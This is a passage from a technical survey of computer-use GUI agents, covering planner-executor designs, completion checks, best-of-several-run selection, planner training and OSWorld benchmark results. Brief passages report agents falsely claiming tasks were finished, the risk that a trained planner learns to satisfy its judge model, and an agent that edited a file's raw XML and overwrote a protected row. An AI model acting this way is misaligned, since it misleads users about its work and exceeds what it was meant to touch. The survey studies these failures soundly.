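- **Completion check.** At the start, the planner writes down what the screen should show when the task is complete, and it reviews these criteria at every step. When it wants to stop, a separate call to the same model judges whether the evidence is good enough. If the judge disagrees, the planner receives the reasons and continues.
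- **Loop breaker.** If the same action has no visible effect twice, the agent must switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, it must change its strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps after every action and can order a change.
- **Search.** The planner can ask a model with web access how to do something, and receives short written instructions.

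One user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red. The agent changed one master slide, a template that controls other slides, and declared the task finished. The judge rejected the result because the visible number was still grey and the file was unsaved. A search then showed that a presentation can have several master slides. The agent found and changed the other one, but the judge rejected the result again and accepted it only after the agent had saved the file.

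The table shows how many percentage points each mechanism raised or lowered the success rate on OSWorld. Gemini 3 Flash is the weaker planner.

| Mechanism | Planner | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion check | Gemini 3 Flash | −11.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| Completion check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Loop breaker | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.2 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
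| Loop breaker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Search | Gemini 3 Flash | −9.7 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Search | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | positive | +2.2 | +1.6 |

All three mechanisms hurt Flash at 15 steps and helped it at 100. At 100 steps, Flash gained more than Sonnet from the loop breaker and search, but less from the completion check. Han and colleagues explain that the mechanisms use up actions, and Flash already needs more actions than Sonnet to complete a task. At 15 steps, the completion check reduced Flash's false claims of success from 63 tasks to 28, but it also eliminated about 41 real successes. On WindowsAgentArena, each mechanism added 8 to 11 points for Flash at only 50 steps, so the number of steps needed depends on the tasks.

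At 100 steps, Flash with all three mechanisms completed 68.8% of OSWorld tasks, while Sonnet with none of them completed 69.2%. The extra computation brought the weaker planner almost level with a stronger one that had no help. Some of that help came from a better model, though, because Gemini 3 Pro did the searching for Flash.

The three mechanisms raised Flash's success rate from 65.1% to 77.2% on a chosen set of 60 tasks with a 100-step limit, at a moderate added cost. Model calls rose from 28 to 47 per task, and the recorded cost rose from at least $0.14 to at least $0.32.

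Weaker models may not be able to use the feedback. Lee and Choi gave Qwen simplified versions of the loop breaker and completion check. After a warning that it was in a loop, Qwen repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. After the check rejected a claim that the task was finished, Qwen made the claim again 73.4% of the time. With both, its success rate rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

Restricting Qwen's choices worked better than explaining its mistake to it. When the agent is in a loop, the framework samples four more actions, removes those that would continue the loop, and lets Qwen choose from the rest. When Qwen marks the task as finished, the framework samples four more answers and accepts this only if every valid answer agrees. This raised success to 38.8%, averaged over five runs, and took only 10% more time. Sampling therefore helped this weak planner when used only at moments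 of likely failure. It can't break a loop if every sample repeats the same mistake, but that happened in only 8.4% of the loops.

### Running the whole task several times

A framework can also let the agent finish several complete episodes before choosing between them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with Agent S3:

1. The framework starts several identical virtual computers, and the agent attempts the task separately on each.
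2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after and writes down what changed. For a click, it also receives a mark at the click point and an enlarged view of the area.
3. A judge reads the accounts of all the runs side by side, together with their first and last screenshots, and picks one run.

Judging is easier here than in GTA1 because the judge has the results of each series of actions. With GPT-5 as the planner, success on OSWorld rose from an average of 62.6% for one run to 69.9% with ten. Five runs with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%, just above the human rate.

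Weaker planners can gain more from extra runs than stronger ones. GPT-5 Mini completed 49.8% of tasks in a single run and 60.2% when GPT-5 chose from ten runs. That is close to GPT-5's own single-run rate, but it takes ten attempts by the smaller model and a judge stronger than the planner.

Comparing the runs directly was essential. When a judge scored each of Mini's ten runs separately and the framework kept the highest-scoring one, success was only 50.4%, hardly better than a single run. Absolute scores may not separate good runs from bad ones. In an example from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge scored 180 runs on 36 terminal tasks, where agents type commands instead of using a GUI. Every task had both successful and failed runs, but 139 of the 180 runs scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

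Selection among whole runs is the most expensive of these methods. A single GPT-5 run costs $0.72 on average and takes about 15 minutes, so ten cost $7.20 before any judging. At that price, each additional completed task costs roughly $90 or more. Fewer, shorter runs can still help, as four runs of up to 50 steps each beat one run of up to 100 steps by about four points. But if the total number of steps is very small, one run is better because the short ones end before the task is finished.

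Scores from several runs can also make a planner look better than it is. Han and colleagues list 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena for Agent S3 with GPT-5, but that score comes from choosing from three runs. A single run completed 50.2% of tasks, about the same as GTA1 with GPT-5.

The method needs several copies of the same starting state, which are easy to make on a virtual computer but rarely available on a person's own desktop. Even on separate computers, ten agents asked to send the same email from a shared online account could send it ten times.

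### When the judge is wrong or every run fails

The results for ten GPT-5 runs show how much a better judge could raise the success rate. The shares below follow from the success rate, the judge's accuracy and the number of tasks with mixed results.

| Result of the ten runs | Share of tasks | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | About 35% | None needed |
| Some succeeded and some failed | 44% | The judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time |
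| All failed | About 21% | No choice could help |

On the tasks with mixed results, the judge chose correctly 78.4% of the time, a useful but modest improvement over the roughly 62% expected from a random choice. A perfect judge would have raised overall success from 69.9% to about 79%. On the remaining tasks, all ten attempts failed. Another run, like another try at a missed click, helps only if it has a real chance of going differently.

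The judge's accuracy may be higher than 78.4%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the choices that OSWorld's scripts had marked as wrong, decided that most were valid solutions, and raised the figure to 92.8%. But they reviewed only those rejected choices, so the review could not lower the score. Of the 12 errors they confirmed, eight came from inaccurate accounts of what had happened. In one, the model missed a minus sign and recorded a photo's vibrancy as 17 instead of −17. In the remaining four errors, the agent had not detected changes its own code had already made, and the judge chose runs with a longer account of work on the screen.

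A judge that uses the same model as the planner can repeat the planner's mistakes. If the model mistakes "Power Saver" for the dimming switch when planning, it will probably make the same mistake when judging. VLAA-GUI uses the same model for both and instructs the judge to be extremely strict, but at 100 steps more than 86% of failed tasks still ended with the judge accepting a false claim of success. The shared model doesn't explain all of these errors, because some mistakes, such as wrong content in a saved file, don't show on the screen.

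To test stronger judges, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran another version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B ten times on each OSWorld task, then changed the models that described and compared the runs.

| Model that describes the runs | Model that chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | No selection | 33.3% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 44.7% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

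Qwen gained 7.6 points by judging its own runs and 18.2 when GPT-5 did both jobs. Qwen had often completed a task in one of its ten attempts but couldn't recognise the successful one. Even with ten attempts and GPT-5's help, it remained 11 points behind a single GPT-5 run. GPT-5 may simply be a better judge, so the experiment doesn't show how many of Qwen's wrong choices came from beliefs it shared with the planner.

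A strong judge can also make sampling useful at individual steps. *Mid-Harness* (2026) tested this on terminal tasks with a fixed nine-billion-parameter model. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose each action from four candidates, the agent completed 64.6% of tasks, and with eight candidates it completed 68.0%.

Using different planners makes it less likely that every run contains the same mistake. With four runs by GPT-5 or four by Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on about 75% of OSWorld tasks. With two runs by each model, this share rose to 79.1%, and the run the judge chose succeeded on 71.6% of tasks. With one run each by GPT-5, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the run the judge chose succeeded on only 68.4%.

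*SCALECUA* (2026) reports that training raised the OSWorld success rate of a nine-billion-parameter single-model agent from 41.8% to 68.7%. This 27-point gain is larger than even the 18-point gain with GPT-5 as judge.

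## Can the planner be trained or informed on its own?

Developers can train a planner while leaving the executor unchanged, or give it written instructions for software it doesn't know. Both methods have raised success rates, but training barely helped one newer model, and instructions that an agent finds for itself help much less than correct ones.

### One score for the whole episode

Wu and colleagues trained their planner by reinforcement learning and froze the actor and the memory manager, so those two models stayed as they were. The training used 320 tasks on Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and Allrecipes. The team kept only tasks that had succeeded at least once in six trial runs, because a task that always fails gives the planner nothing to imitate. Training then repeats three steps:

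1. The agent attempts a task eight times.
2. A judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, looks at the plans, screenshots and final answer of each episode. It gives 5 points for full success, 3 for partial success and 1 for failure. It scores each episode three times, and the most common score counts.
3. The training compares each episode's score with the others in its group, and applies the result to every planning step in that episode.

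The comparison uses the same kind of group-normalised advantage as GTA1's click training:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of a whole episode, not of a single click. Suppose two of the eight episodes score 5, one scores 3 and five score 1. Then the average r̄ is 2.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 1.71. Every planning step in the successful episodes gets an advantage of about +1.60, every step in the partial success gets +0.44, and every step in the failures gets −0.73.

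This way of assigning blame is coarse. Suppose the planner correctly opens Settings and then the Power panel, but mistakes "Power Saver" for the screen-dimming switch. All three steps get the same negative advantage, although two were right. The planner is also penalized if its plan was good but the actor picked the wrong element. Good steps should average a higher advantage than bad ones because they also appear in successful runs, but only over many episodes. Wu's team acknowledge the problem and suggest scoring individual steps in future.

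Single-model agents have a version of the same problem within one reply. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACT* that a model can write a correct plan and then a wrong action, and that ordinary training penalizes both. Their method tries to preserve the correct plan and repair only the action. It raised success on AndroidWorld from 60.34% to 68.97%.

### What planner-only training gained

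Wu's team tested three models on nine groups of tasks from the web benchmarks WebVoyager, Mind2Web and MMInA. The table shows average success rates. "Split agent" means the full framework with planner, actor and memory manager.

| Model | Single model | Single model, trained | Split agent | Split agent, planner trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 21.1% | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
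| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

The split agent with a trained planner did best at every model size, beating a single model trained on the same tasks by 3 to 9 points. But training improved the single models more (by 13.2, 13.6 and 8.4 points) than the planners (by 11.6, 7.7 and 0.6 points). Much of the split agent's lead, and nearly all of it with the 8B model, therefore comes from the framework and its extra model calls.

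The 8B model's average gain was tiny because its score rose from about 44% to 49% on the four websites used for training but fell from about 28% to 26% on the other five groups of tasks. The 7B model improved on both, by about 10 points on the training websites and 6 elsewhere. Some of the groups seem to have only about 30 tasks, so the 8B model's loss could be chance, but its results show no sign that what it learned carried over to new sites.

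The judge is also a problem, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B both gave the training rewards and decided which WebVoyager and Mind2Web tasks had succeeded. A planner could therefore improve its score by learning what this model tends to accept. Wu's team found that the judge agreed exactly with human annotators about 88% of the time on 100 episodes, which supports its general accuracy but doesn't rule this out. The 100 MMInA tasks are a partial check, because a language model scores them by comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one. On these tasks, training took the 3B model from 15% to 23%, the 7B model from 41% to 44%, and the 8B model from 54% down to 51%. These changes are mostly smaller than those on the training websites, but poor transfer could explain that just as well as learning to satisfy the judge, since the MMInA tasks all use Wikipedia, which wasn't a training site.

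The researchers also tried training other parts of the agent. Averaged over the four WebVoyager sites, the 7B agent completed about 41% of tasks before training, 48% after planner-only training, 40% after actor-only training and 41% after joint training. Two limits of the experiment weaken this as evidence for training the planner alone. "Joint training" meant one set of weights playing both roles, because Wu's team didn't have the computing resources to train two separate models together. And since their actor picks elements by number, training it couldn't have improved its pointing.

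### Scoring each plan through the executor

A planner can get feedback on single steps if its training takes into account what the executor does with each plan. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired a trainable planner, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a fixed executor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, in *CODA*. The planner writes what to do next and names the target element, and the executor turns this into a mouse or keyboard command. They reason that only the planner needs retraining, because clicking skills carry over from one program to another while planning has to adapt to each program.

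The framework first collects episodes that a judge accepts as clean successes. For a step in one of these episodes, the planner writes several alternative plans and the executor turns each into an action. A plan earns one point if the resulting action is of the right type, such as a click, and up to one more for how closely the action's details match those in the successful episode. The advantage formula is the same as before, but a mistake at step nine no longer affects the score for step two. However, a plan that takes a different but equally good route scores badly, as it would in an offline test.

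The method also needs a reliable judge of whether an episode succeeded. When a single 72-billion-parameter model judged 377 episodes in scientific software, only 41.5% of the episodes it accepted were real successes. Combining two models, several votes and screenshots at different resolutions raised that share to 69.5%. If the training episodes were similar to these, about three in ten of the episodes the planner learned from were failures accepted as successes.

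CODA still clearly improved results on ScienceBoard, a benchmark that uses scientific programs for subjects such as biochemistry and astronomy. The table gives average success over eight attempts.

| Agent | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the executor model | 5.14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the untrained planner model | 7.57% |
| CODA with a separate trained planner for each of four programs | 14.39% |
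| CODA with one planner for all four | 21.04% |

Sun and colleagues made the final planner by fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen on about 770 successful episodes from the four specialists. It did better than the specialists, and they report that reinforcement learning on all four programs at once had worked less well. The results don't include a separate score for the untrained planner with UI-TARS, so part of the first improvement may come from separating planning from execution.

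Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) split the planner's job between a coordinator and a state tracker in *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*. Their system, CES, has a coordinator that reads the task and the screen and writes one instruction for the executor. The state tracker, which sees only text, keeps a running summary of what the agent has done. They added it because screenshots are a poor record of progress. A phone's home screen, for example, looks the same at step two and step twenty. When they gave three GUI models two screenshots from the same task and asked which came first, the models did well with neighbouring steps and much worse with distant ones.

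They trained the coordinator first, using correct summaries from the data, and then froze it and trained the state tracker. In both stages, the reward depended mainly on whether a frozen executor, GUI-R1-7B, ended up taking the recorded action. Then they connected the trained pair to executors that had played no part in the training. The table shows the share of correct steps on two offline phone tests. (The paper calls these success rates, but they score single steps rather than whole tasks.)

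| Executor | Test | Executor alone | Same model prompted to play all three roles | With the trained coordinator and state tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | GUI-Odyssey | 32.49% | 14.44% | 38.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | GUI-Odyssey | 35.82% | 37.53% | 46.65% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | GUI-Odyssey | 39.60% | 53.88% | 56.75% |
| UI-R1-3B | AMEX | 35.81% | 29.12% | 43.38% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AMEX | 40.48% | 44.91% | 47.24% |
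| GUI-Owl-32B | AMEX | 43.16% | 56.34% | 52.05% |

The trained pair helped every executor on both tests, so the coordinator hadn't just learned to work with the executor it was trained with. But the pair mattered less for the largest model, GUI-Owl-32B. On GUI-Odyssey, the source of the training data, that model did almost as well by playing all three roles itself with no special training. On AMEX it did better that way, which suggests that a trained planner of seven billion parameters can limit an executor that plans better than it does.

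Deng's team also prompted GPT-5 to act as coordinator and state tracker for GUI-R1-7B. This setup got 42.47% of GUI-Odyssey steps right, compared with 53.69% for the trained pair. This difference does not show that a small model plans better than GPT-5.

The test is offline and gives an agent credit for following the recorded path, and the trained coordinator had learned from recordings in the same collection.

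### What a frozen executor can't learn

Training the planner does not fix the executor's own mistakes. In Deng's failure analysis, CES cut losses of task state from 14% to 2% and planning errors from 12% to 4%, but errors from misreading the screen or from unfamiliar interfaces hardly changed. In one episode, the coordinator correctly told the executor to open the messaging section of the Tumblr app. The executor wrote that the icon was a bubble with a smiling face at the bottom of the screen, then clicked a different bubble in the middle.

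A planner can learn to work around some of these weaknesses by finding wordings that the executor follows correctly, because its reward depends on what the executor does. But if the executor can't find an icon however the planner describes it, every plan in the group gets the same low score. The planner then learns nothing from that step, and the executor doesn't learn to recognize the icon either.

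Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Co-EPG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, therefore train both models. Their executor is a plain grounding model that sees only the screenshot and the planner's description. Each round has three stages:

1. Both models train on the current set of descriptions and click points.
2. The planner practises by reinforcement learning. A reply earns nothing if it has the wrong operation or the wrong text to enter. Otherwise, its reward depends on whether grounding models click inside the target's box when they read its description.
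3. The improved planner writes new descriptions, and grounding models test them. The ones that lead to a correct click become training data for the next round.

The grounding model's results show which of the planner's descriptions work, and those descriptions give the grounding model the kind of text it will actually receive. To make the reward depend less on one model's weaknesses, the team combined the outputs of several grounding models and gave more weight to the confident ones. This raised the final score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

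In one example, the agent had to search for a parking space within 10 miles of a given zip code. After one round, the planner mixed up two fields and proposed typing 50, the minimum price. After two rounds, it chose the right field and value but called the field "the miles input field", and the click missed. After three rounds, it used the on-screen label, "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the click succeeded. With a frozen grounding model, the planner could perhaps still have learned that wording, but the grounding model couldn't have learned to handle the vaguer wording better.

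| Correct steps on Mind2Web | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B models | 53.5% | 55.0% | 58.4% |
| 7B models without reinforcement learning | 52.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| 3B models | 46.6% | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| 3B models without reinforcement learning | 44.9% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

Most of the improvement between rounds also appears without reinforcement learning, so it comes mainly from the new training data. The method used 6,862 labelled steps, while AGUVIS-7B, a single-model agent that scored 57.2%, used 283,500. The experiments don't include a version in which the planner goes through all three rounds while the grounding model stays frozen, so it is unclear how much training the grounding model as well helped. The test is offline, so it doesn't measure how many more whole tasks the agent would complete.

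Developers are still using both designs. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* describes a 2026 system for live iPhone apps that trains its planner with reinforcement learning, running 512 episodes at once on virtual devices. *UIAnchor* (2026) presents a phone agent whose planner and executor each have their own trainable add-on weights, and only the program that reads the screen stays fixed.

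### Does training teach new facts about software?

A planner may reason well but lack knowledge of the software, such as where to find a setting. In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this lack of knowledge is a main cause of failure, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improve reasoning, planning and grounding but add little new knowledge of software.

Their benchmark has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms. Some are about what a button does or whether a control is switched on. Others are about what an action will change, how to order a set of steps, or whether a task is complete. The team marks the relevant part of the screen where necessary, so that a model doesn't fail merely because it can't find the element.

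UI-TARS-1.5-7B makes a useful comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model its developers trained it from:

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task complete? | 17.01% | 39.84% |
| What is the right order of steps? | 48.87% | 55.34% |
| What does this control do? | 67.77% | 59.48% |
| What will this action change? | 52.59% | 22.76% |

Training for interface work made UI-TARS better at judging and ordering steps, but worse at answering questions about controls and their effects. This fits Shi's argument, though not perfectly. The team also found that UI-TARS had become worse at following instructions and often ignored the marks on the screenshot, so some of the drop in its score on those questions may reflect how it answers rather than what it knows.

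Their tests on OSWorld are more direct. UI-TARS couldn't add a note to a presentation slide in any of 32 attempts, because it kept inserting comments or text boxes. Once the researchers told it that the Notes pane has to be switched on in the View menu, it completed the task.

Shi and colleagues added a written plan to each OSWorld task. UI-TARS completed 24.81% of tasks without a plan, 27.59% with a plan by GPT-4o, 28.20% with a human plan and 30.79% with a plan by o3. The plans therefore added roughly 10 to 22 completed tasks without any training. These gains are fairly modest, considering that the human plans should have been correct. The agent still had to follow each plan on the screen and notice when something had gone wrong.

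Training can probably teach a planner about a program if the training includes that program, so the claim that training adds little knowledge seems too strong as a general rule. CODA's planner practised on the programs it was later tested on, and the share of tasks it completed at least once in eight attempts rose from 19.49% to 39.96%. That share should have risen much less if training had only made the planner more consistent at things it could already do. The addition of UI-TARS may explain some of the increase, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Training is much less likely to help with a program the planner has never used, and no developer can train a planner on every program.

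### Looking up the instructions

The planner can instead look up the steps. *PGGA* (Hsiung, Chen and colleagues) tested this on 57 iPhone settings tasks, such as changing the phone's language to Spanish. The planner, GPT-5.4, searches the web and writes a numbered list of steps. An executor then follows the list, matching each step to the current screen.

They compared three conditions: no plan, a plan from the web search, and an "expert" plan that a language model wrote from the correct sequence of taps. PGGA-2B is a small model that the team had trained from ShowUI-2B to follow plans.

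| Executor | No plan | Plan from web search | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1.75% | 3.51% | 3.51% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.00% | 29.82% | 45.61% |
| PGGA-2B | 7.02% | 19.30% | 54.39% |

Good instructions greatly helped the two better executors. The share of steps on which GTA1-7B tapped the right element also rose, from 40.66% with no plan to 82.99% with an expert plan. Its pointing ability was the same throughout, so about 70% of its apparent tapping errors without a plan came from not knowing what to tap. GTA1-7B is a grounding model and normally has a planner to tell it what to do, which makes the zero in the first column less surprising.

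Even the expert plans barely helped ShowUI-2B, so an executor has to be able to use a plan before a better one can help. PGGA-2B had learned to use plans, but it followed them too literally. If a plan from the web search left out a step or put two in the wrong order, PGGA-2B tended to follow the mistake, while GTA1-7B was better at ignoring it.

The gap between expert and web plans probably overstates how bad the web plans were. The step scores are all consistent with fractions of the same 241 recorded steps, which suggests that the agents saw recorded screens rather than a working phone. The expert plans describe exactly those recordings, so a web plan that reached the same setting by another route would have lost points. The expert plans also represent an upper limit that a developer couldn't reach in practice, because writing them requires already knowing the correct steps.

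Other attempts to supply knowledge have had mixed results. In *DocOS* (2026), access to external documents raised GUI-Owl-7B's score only from 5.27 to 5.58. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) describes an agent that turns the relevant pages of a manual into a plan before it starts. The plan stays fixed for the whole episode, although the agent still chooses each action from the current screen. *TutorialGUI* (2026) combines official tutorials with practice in the program to build a library of reusable skills, without changing the model. Hsiung's team suggest that agents should also check a retrieved plan against the screen and write a new one when the two disagree. That would have helped PGGA-2B, but it again requires a planner that can recognise when its instructions are wrong.

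## Do single models that plan and click make the split unnecessary?

For the strongest models, a separate grounding model now seems to add little. Single models had caught up with planner-executor agents by the end of 2025 and are now well ahead of those that don't also run code. The split still helps when the planner is bad at locating what to click, and it takes very little extra time.

### How single models caught up

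In mid-2025, agents that split planning from clicking performed about as well as single models that did both. GTA1-7B with o3 as the planner completed 45.2% of the original OSWorld tasks within 100 steps, while OpenAI's single-model agent built on o3 completed 42.9% within 200. Savarese and colleagues presented this as the first evidence that a two-stage agent could compete, contrary to the assumption that single models were inherently better. GTA1 achieved its score by choosing among eight proposals at each step, and with only one proposal it completed 43.4%.

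Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard includes later results and marks which agents have a separate channel for running code, so the table can leave out frameworks that have one.

| Date | Best single model | Best framework without code actions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 67.1% |
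| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 67.1% |

The comparison in the last row puts the split at a disadvantage, because UiPath's planner dates from 2025. The leaderboard has no code-free split agent with a planner as strong as Fable 5, so we don't know whether splitting the work would help or hurt that model.

Small single models have improved too. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from H Company with 35 billion parameters, uses about three billion of them at a time and averaged 80.4% over two runs on OSWorld. Gou's team argued in 2024 that no single model was likely to learn every interface. This result makes their argument look weaker, at least for common desktop programs, but OSWorld doesn't cover the many unusual websites they had in mind.

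Newer tests are much harder. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the new benchmark's 108 tasks. It earned 54.8% in partial credit, which is based on how many of a task's checkpoints (about 27 on average) the agent met.

Scores have risen quickly since. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1:

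| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher here than in OpenAI's own test, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Partial credit also hides many unfinished tasks. In Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* results, Claude Opus 5 earned 77.67% in partial credit but fully completed only 44.33% of the tasks.

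### The same model, alone and in a framework

Comparing the best single model with the best framework doesn't separate the effect of the design from the quality of the models. Measuring how much a framework adds to one model is more informative.

| Main model | Alone | In a framework | Can the framework run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% with Jedi-7B | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 67.1% in UiPath's agent | No |
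| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 74.9% in VLAA-GUI | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 71.7% in VLAA-GUI | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% in the Pointer Agent | Yes |

The VLAA-GUI scores come from Han and colleagues, and most of the others come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The score for Opus 4.5 on its own is less certain because it comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, which collects results from elsewhere and doesn't give the step limit.

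The first two rows come closest to testing the split itself. A separate grounding model more than doubled o3's success rate but raised Opus 4.5's by less than one percentage point, or about three tasks. The obvious explanation is that Opus could already locate the elements it needed to click and o3 couldn't. UiPath's grounding model, UI-TARS-1.5, may also be no better at this than Opus, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how much perfect pointing would add.

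The frameworks in the other three rows do much more than split planning from grounding, and their results vary widely. VLAA-GUI added almost nine points to Opus 4.5's score and nothing to Sonnet 4.6's, while the Pointer Agent added more than nine points to Sonnet's.

### What the best frameworks add

A framework, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, tops the August 2026 board with 90.2%, four points above Fable 5. However, the agent can run code, and Fable 5 had no separate channel for doing so. Every framework on the board that scores above UiPath's 67.1% can run code, and two of them also choose the best of ten complete runs.

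The leaderboard doesn't show whether a framework has a separate grounding model. On the benchmark's official site, Xie and colleagues define an "agentic framework" as one or more models in a structured workflow. They describe a planner with a grounder as the common case, but a single model with a few checks around it would also fit the definition.

VLAA-GUI falls between the two designs. Its planner can issue a click itself or call the grounding model, just as it can call a coding or search agent. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure the value of a grounding model that handles every click. Han's team also added VLAA-GUI's completion check, loop breaker and search to CoAct-1, a different framework, and raised CoAct-1's success rate from 65.1% to 70.3% on a subset of OSWorld. None of these mechanisms depends on splitting planning from grounding.

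### Code changes the comparison

Code can replace a long series of clicks, so a framework that runs it may complete more tasks without being better at pointing. *StateAct* describes an agent that works mainly on files and program data through code and delegates some subgoals to a subagent that uses the screen. With Opus 4.8, it fully completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, against 20.6% for the same model working from screenshots, at about a ninth of the cost. Without the screen subagent, its partial credit fell from 61.6% to 45.9%, below the 54.8% that Opus scored from screenshots alone.

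*GUI vs. CLI* compares the two methods more directly on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Agents that could only use the screen and agents that could only use commands got the same goals, starting states and checks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%. The command agents relied on a library of prepared skills, and when the researchers filled gaps in that library, success rose to 69.3%. The researchers used the benchmark's checks to guide those additions, so an agent facing new tasks would probably gain less.

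A comparison that leaves out frameworks with code actions can still include code, because a single model can open a terminal window on the screen and type commands into it. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface. Two single models with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on pointing.

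Avoiding the interface has its own risks. In a task that required adding approved purchases to a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals. More accurate clicking would not have prevented either mistake.

Frameworks can also change the test conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that mixes screen actions with shell commands on OSWorld 2.0. The paper uses Qwen 3.7 Plus for the model-based part of the scoring and to simulate the user who answers the agent's questions, whereas the benchmark's team used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference between its scores and the official ones could come from the framework, the shell commands or the scoring model.

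### Where the time goes

A split agent needs at least two model calls for each click, which could be a serious disadvantage. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) measured how long each part takes by running Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. GPT-4.1 planned, checked whether the last action had worked (reflection), and retrieved advice at the start of each task. UI-TARS-7B-DPO did the grounding on a single graphics card.

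The table gives the lowest and highest average share of time across ten groups of tasks, such as Chrome tasks, GIMP tasks and tasks that use several programs.

| Stage | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Planning | 48.9% to 59.2% |
| Reflection | 15.9% to 45.2% |
| Retrieval | 0.7% to 8.9% |
| Grounding | 3.1% to 6.1% |
| Taking screenshots | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Carrying out actions | 0.9% to 2.3% |

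Planning and reflection together took 75% to 94% of the time. One task, creating a user account with access to a single folder, took more than 40 minutes. Grounding averaged 3.9% of the time on operating-system tasks, which would be about a minute and a half of that task, so merging the two models would have saved very little time.

Grounding is quick because the model is small, receives one screenshot and writes only 12 tokens. The planner's prompt grows with the history, and late steps can take three times as long as early ones. A single-model agent that keeps its full history slows down in the same way. Abhyankar and her co-authors also found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, so planning a more direct route would save far more time than removing the grounding call.

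These figures describe a slow planner from 2025. If planning and reflection take 90% of the time and grounding takes 4%, a planner ten times faster would raise grounding's share to about 21%, and the extra call would become a noticeable part of the total time. Methods that zoom in or consult several grounding models would raise that share further.

Planners are getting faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are faster than a typical skilled person, although the person would normally finish the task.

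The large model also accounts for most of the cost. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. A few hundred calls to a seven-billion-parameter grounding model would add little to either bill. The small model saves money only if it lets a developer use a cheaper planner or takes over work that the expensive model would otherwise do.

### Several clicks from one screenshot

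Single models have a more useful speed advantage when they can act several times before looking at the screen again. With this batching, Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task instead of about 190, with almost five tool calls per step. The cost hardly changed, and it fully completed 20.6% of tasks instead of 18.5%, a difference of about two tasks.

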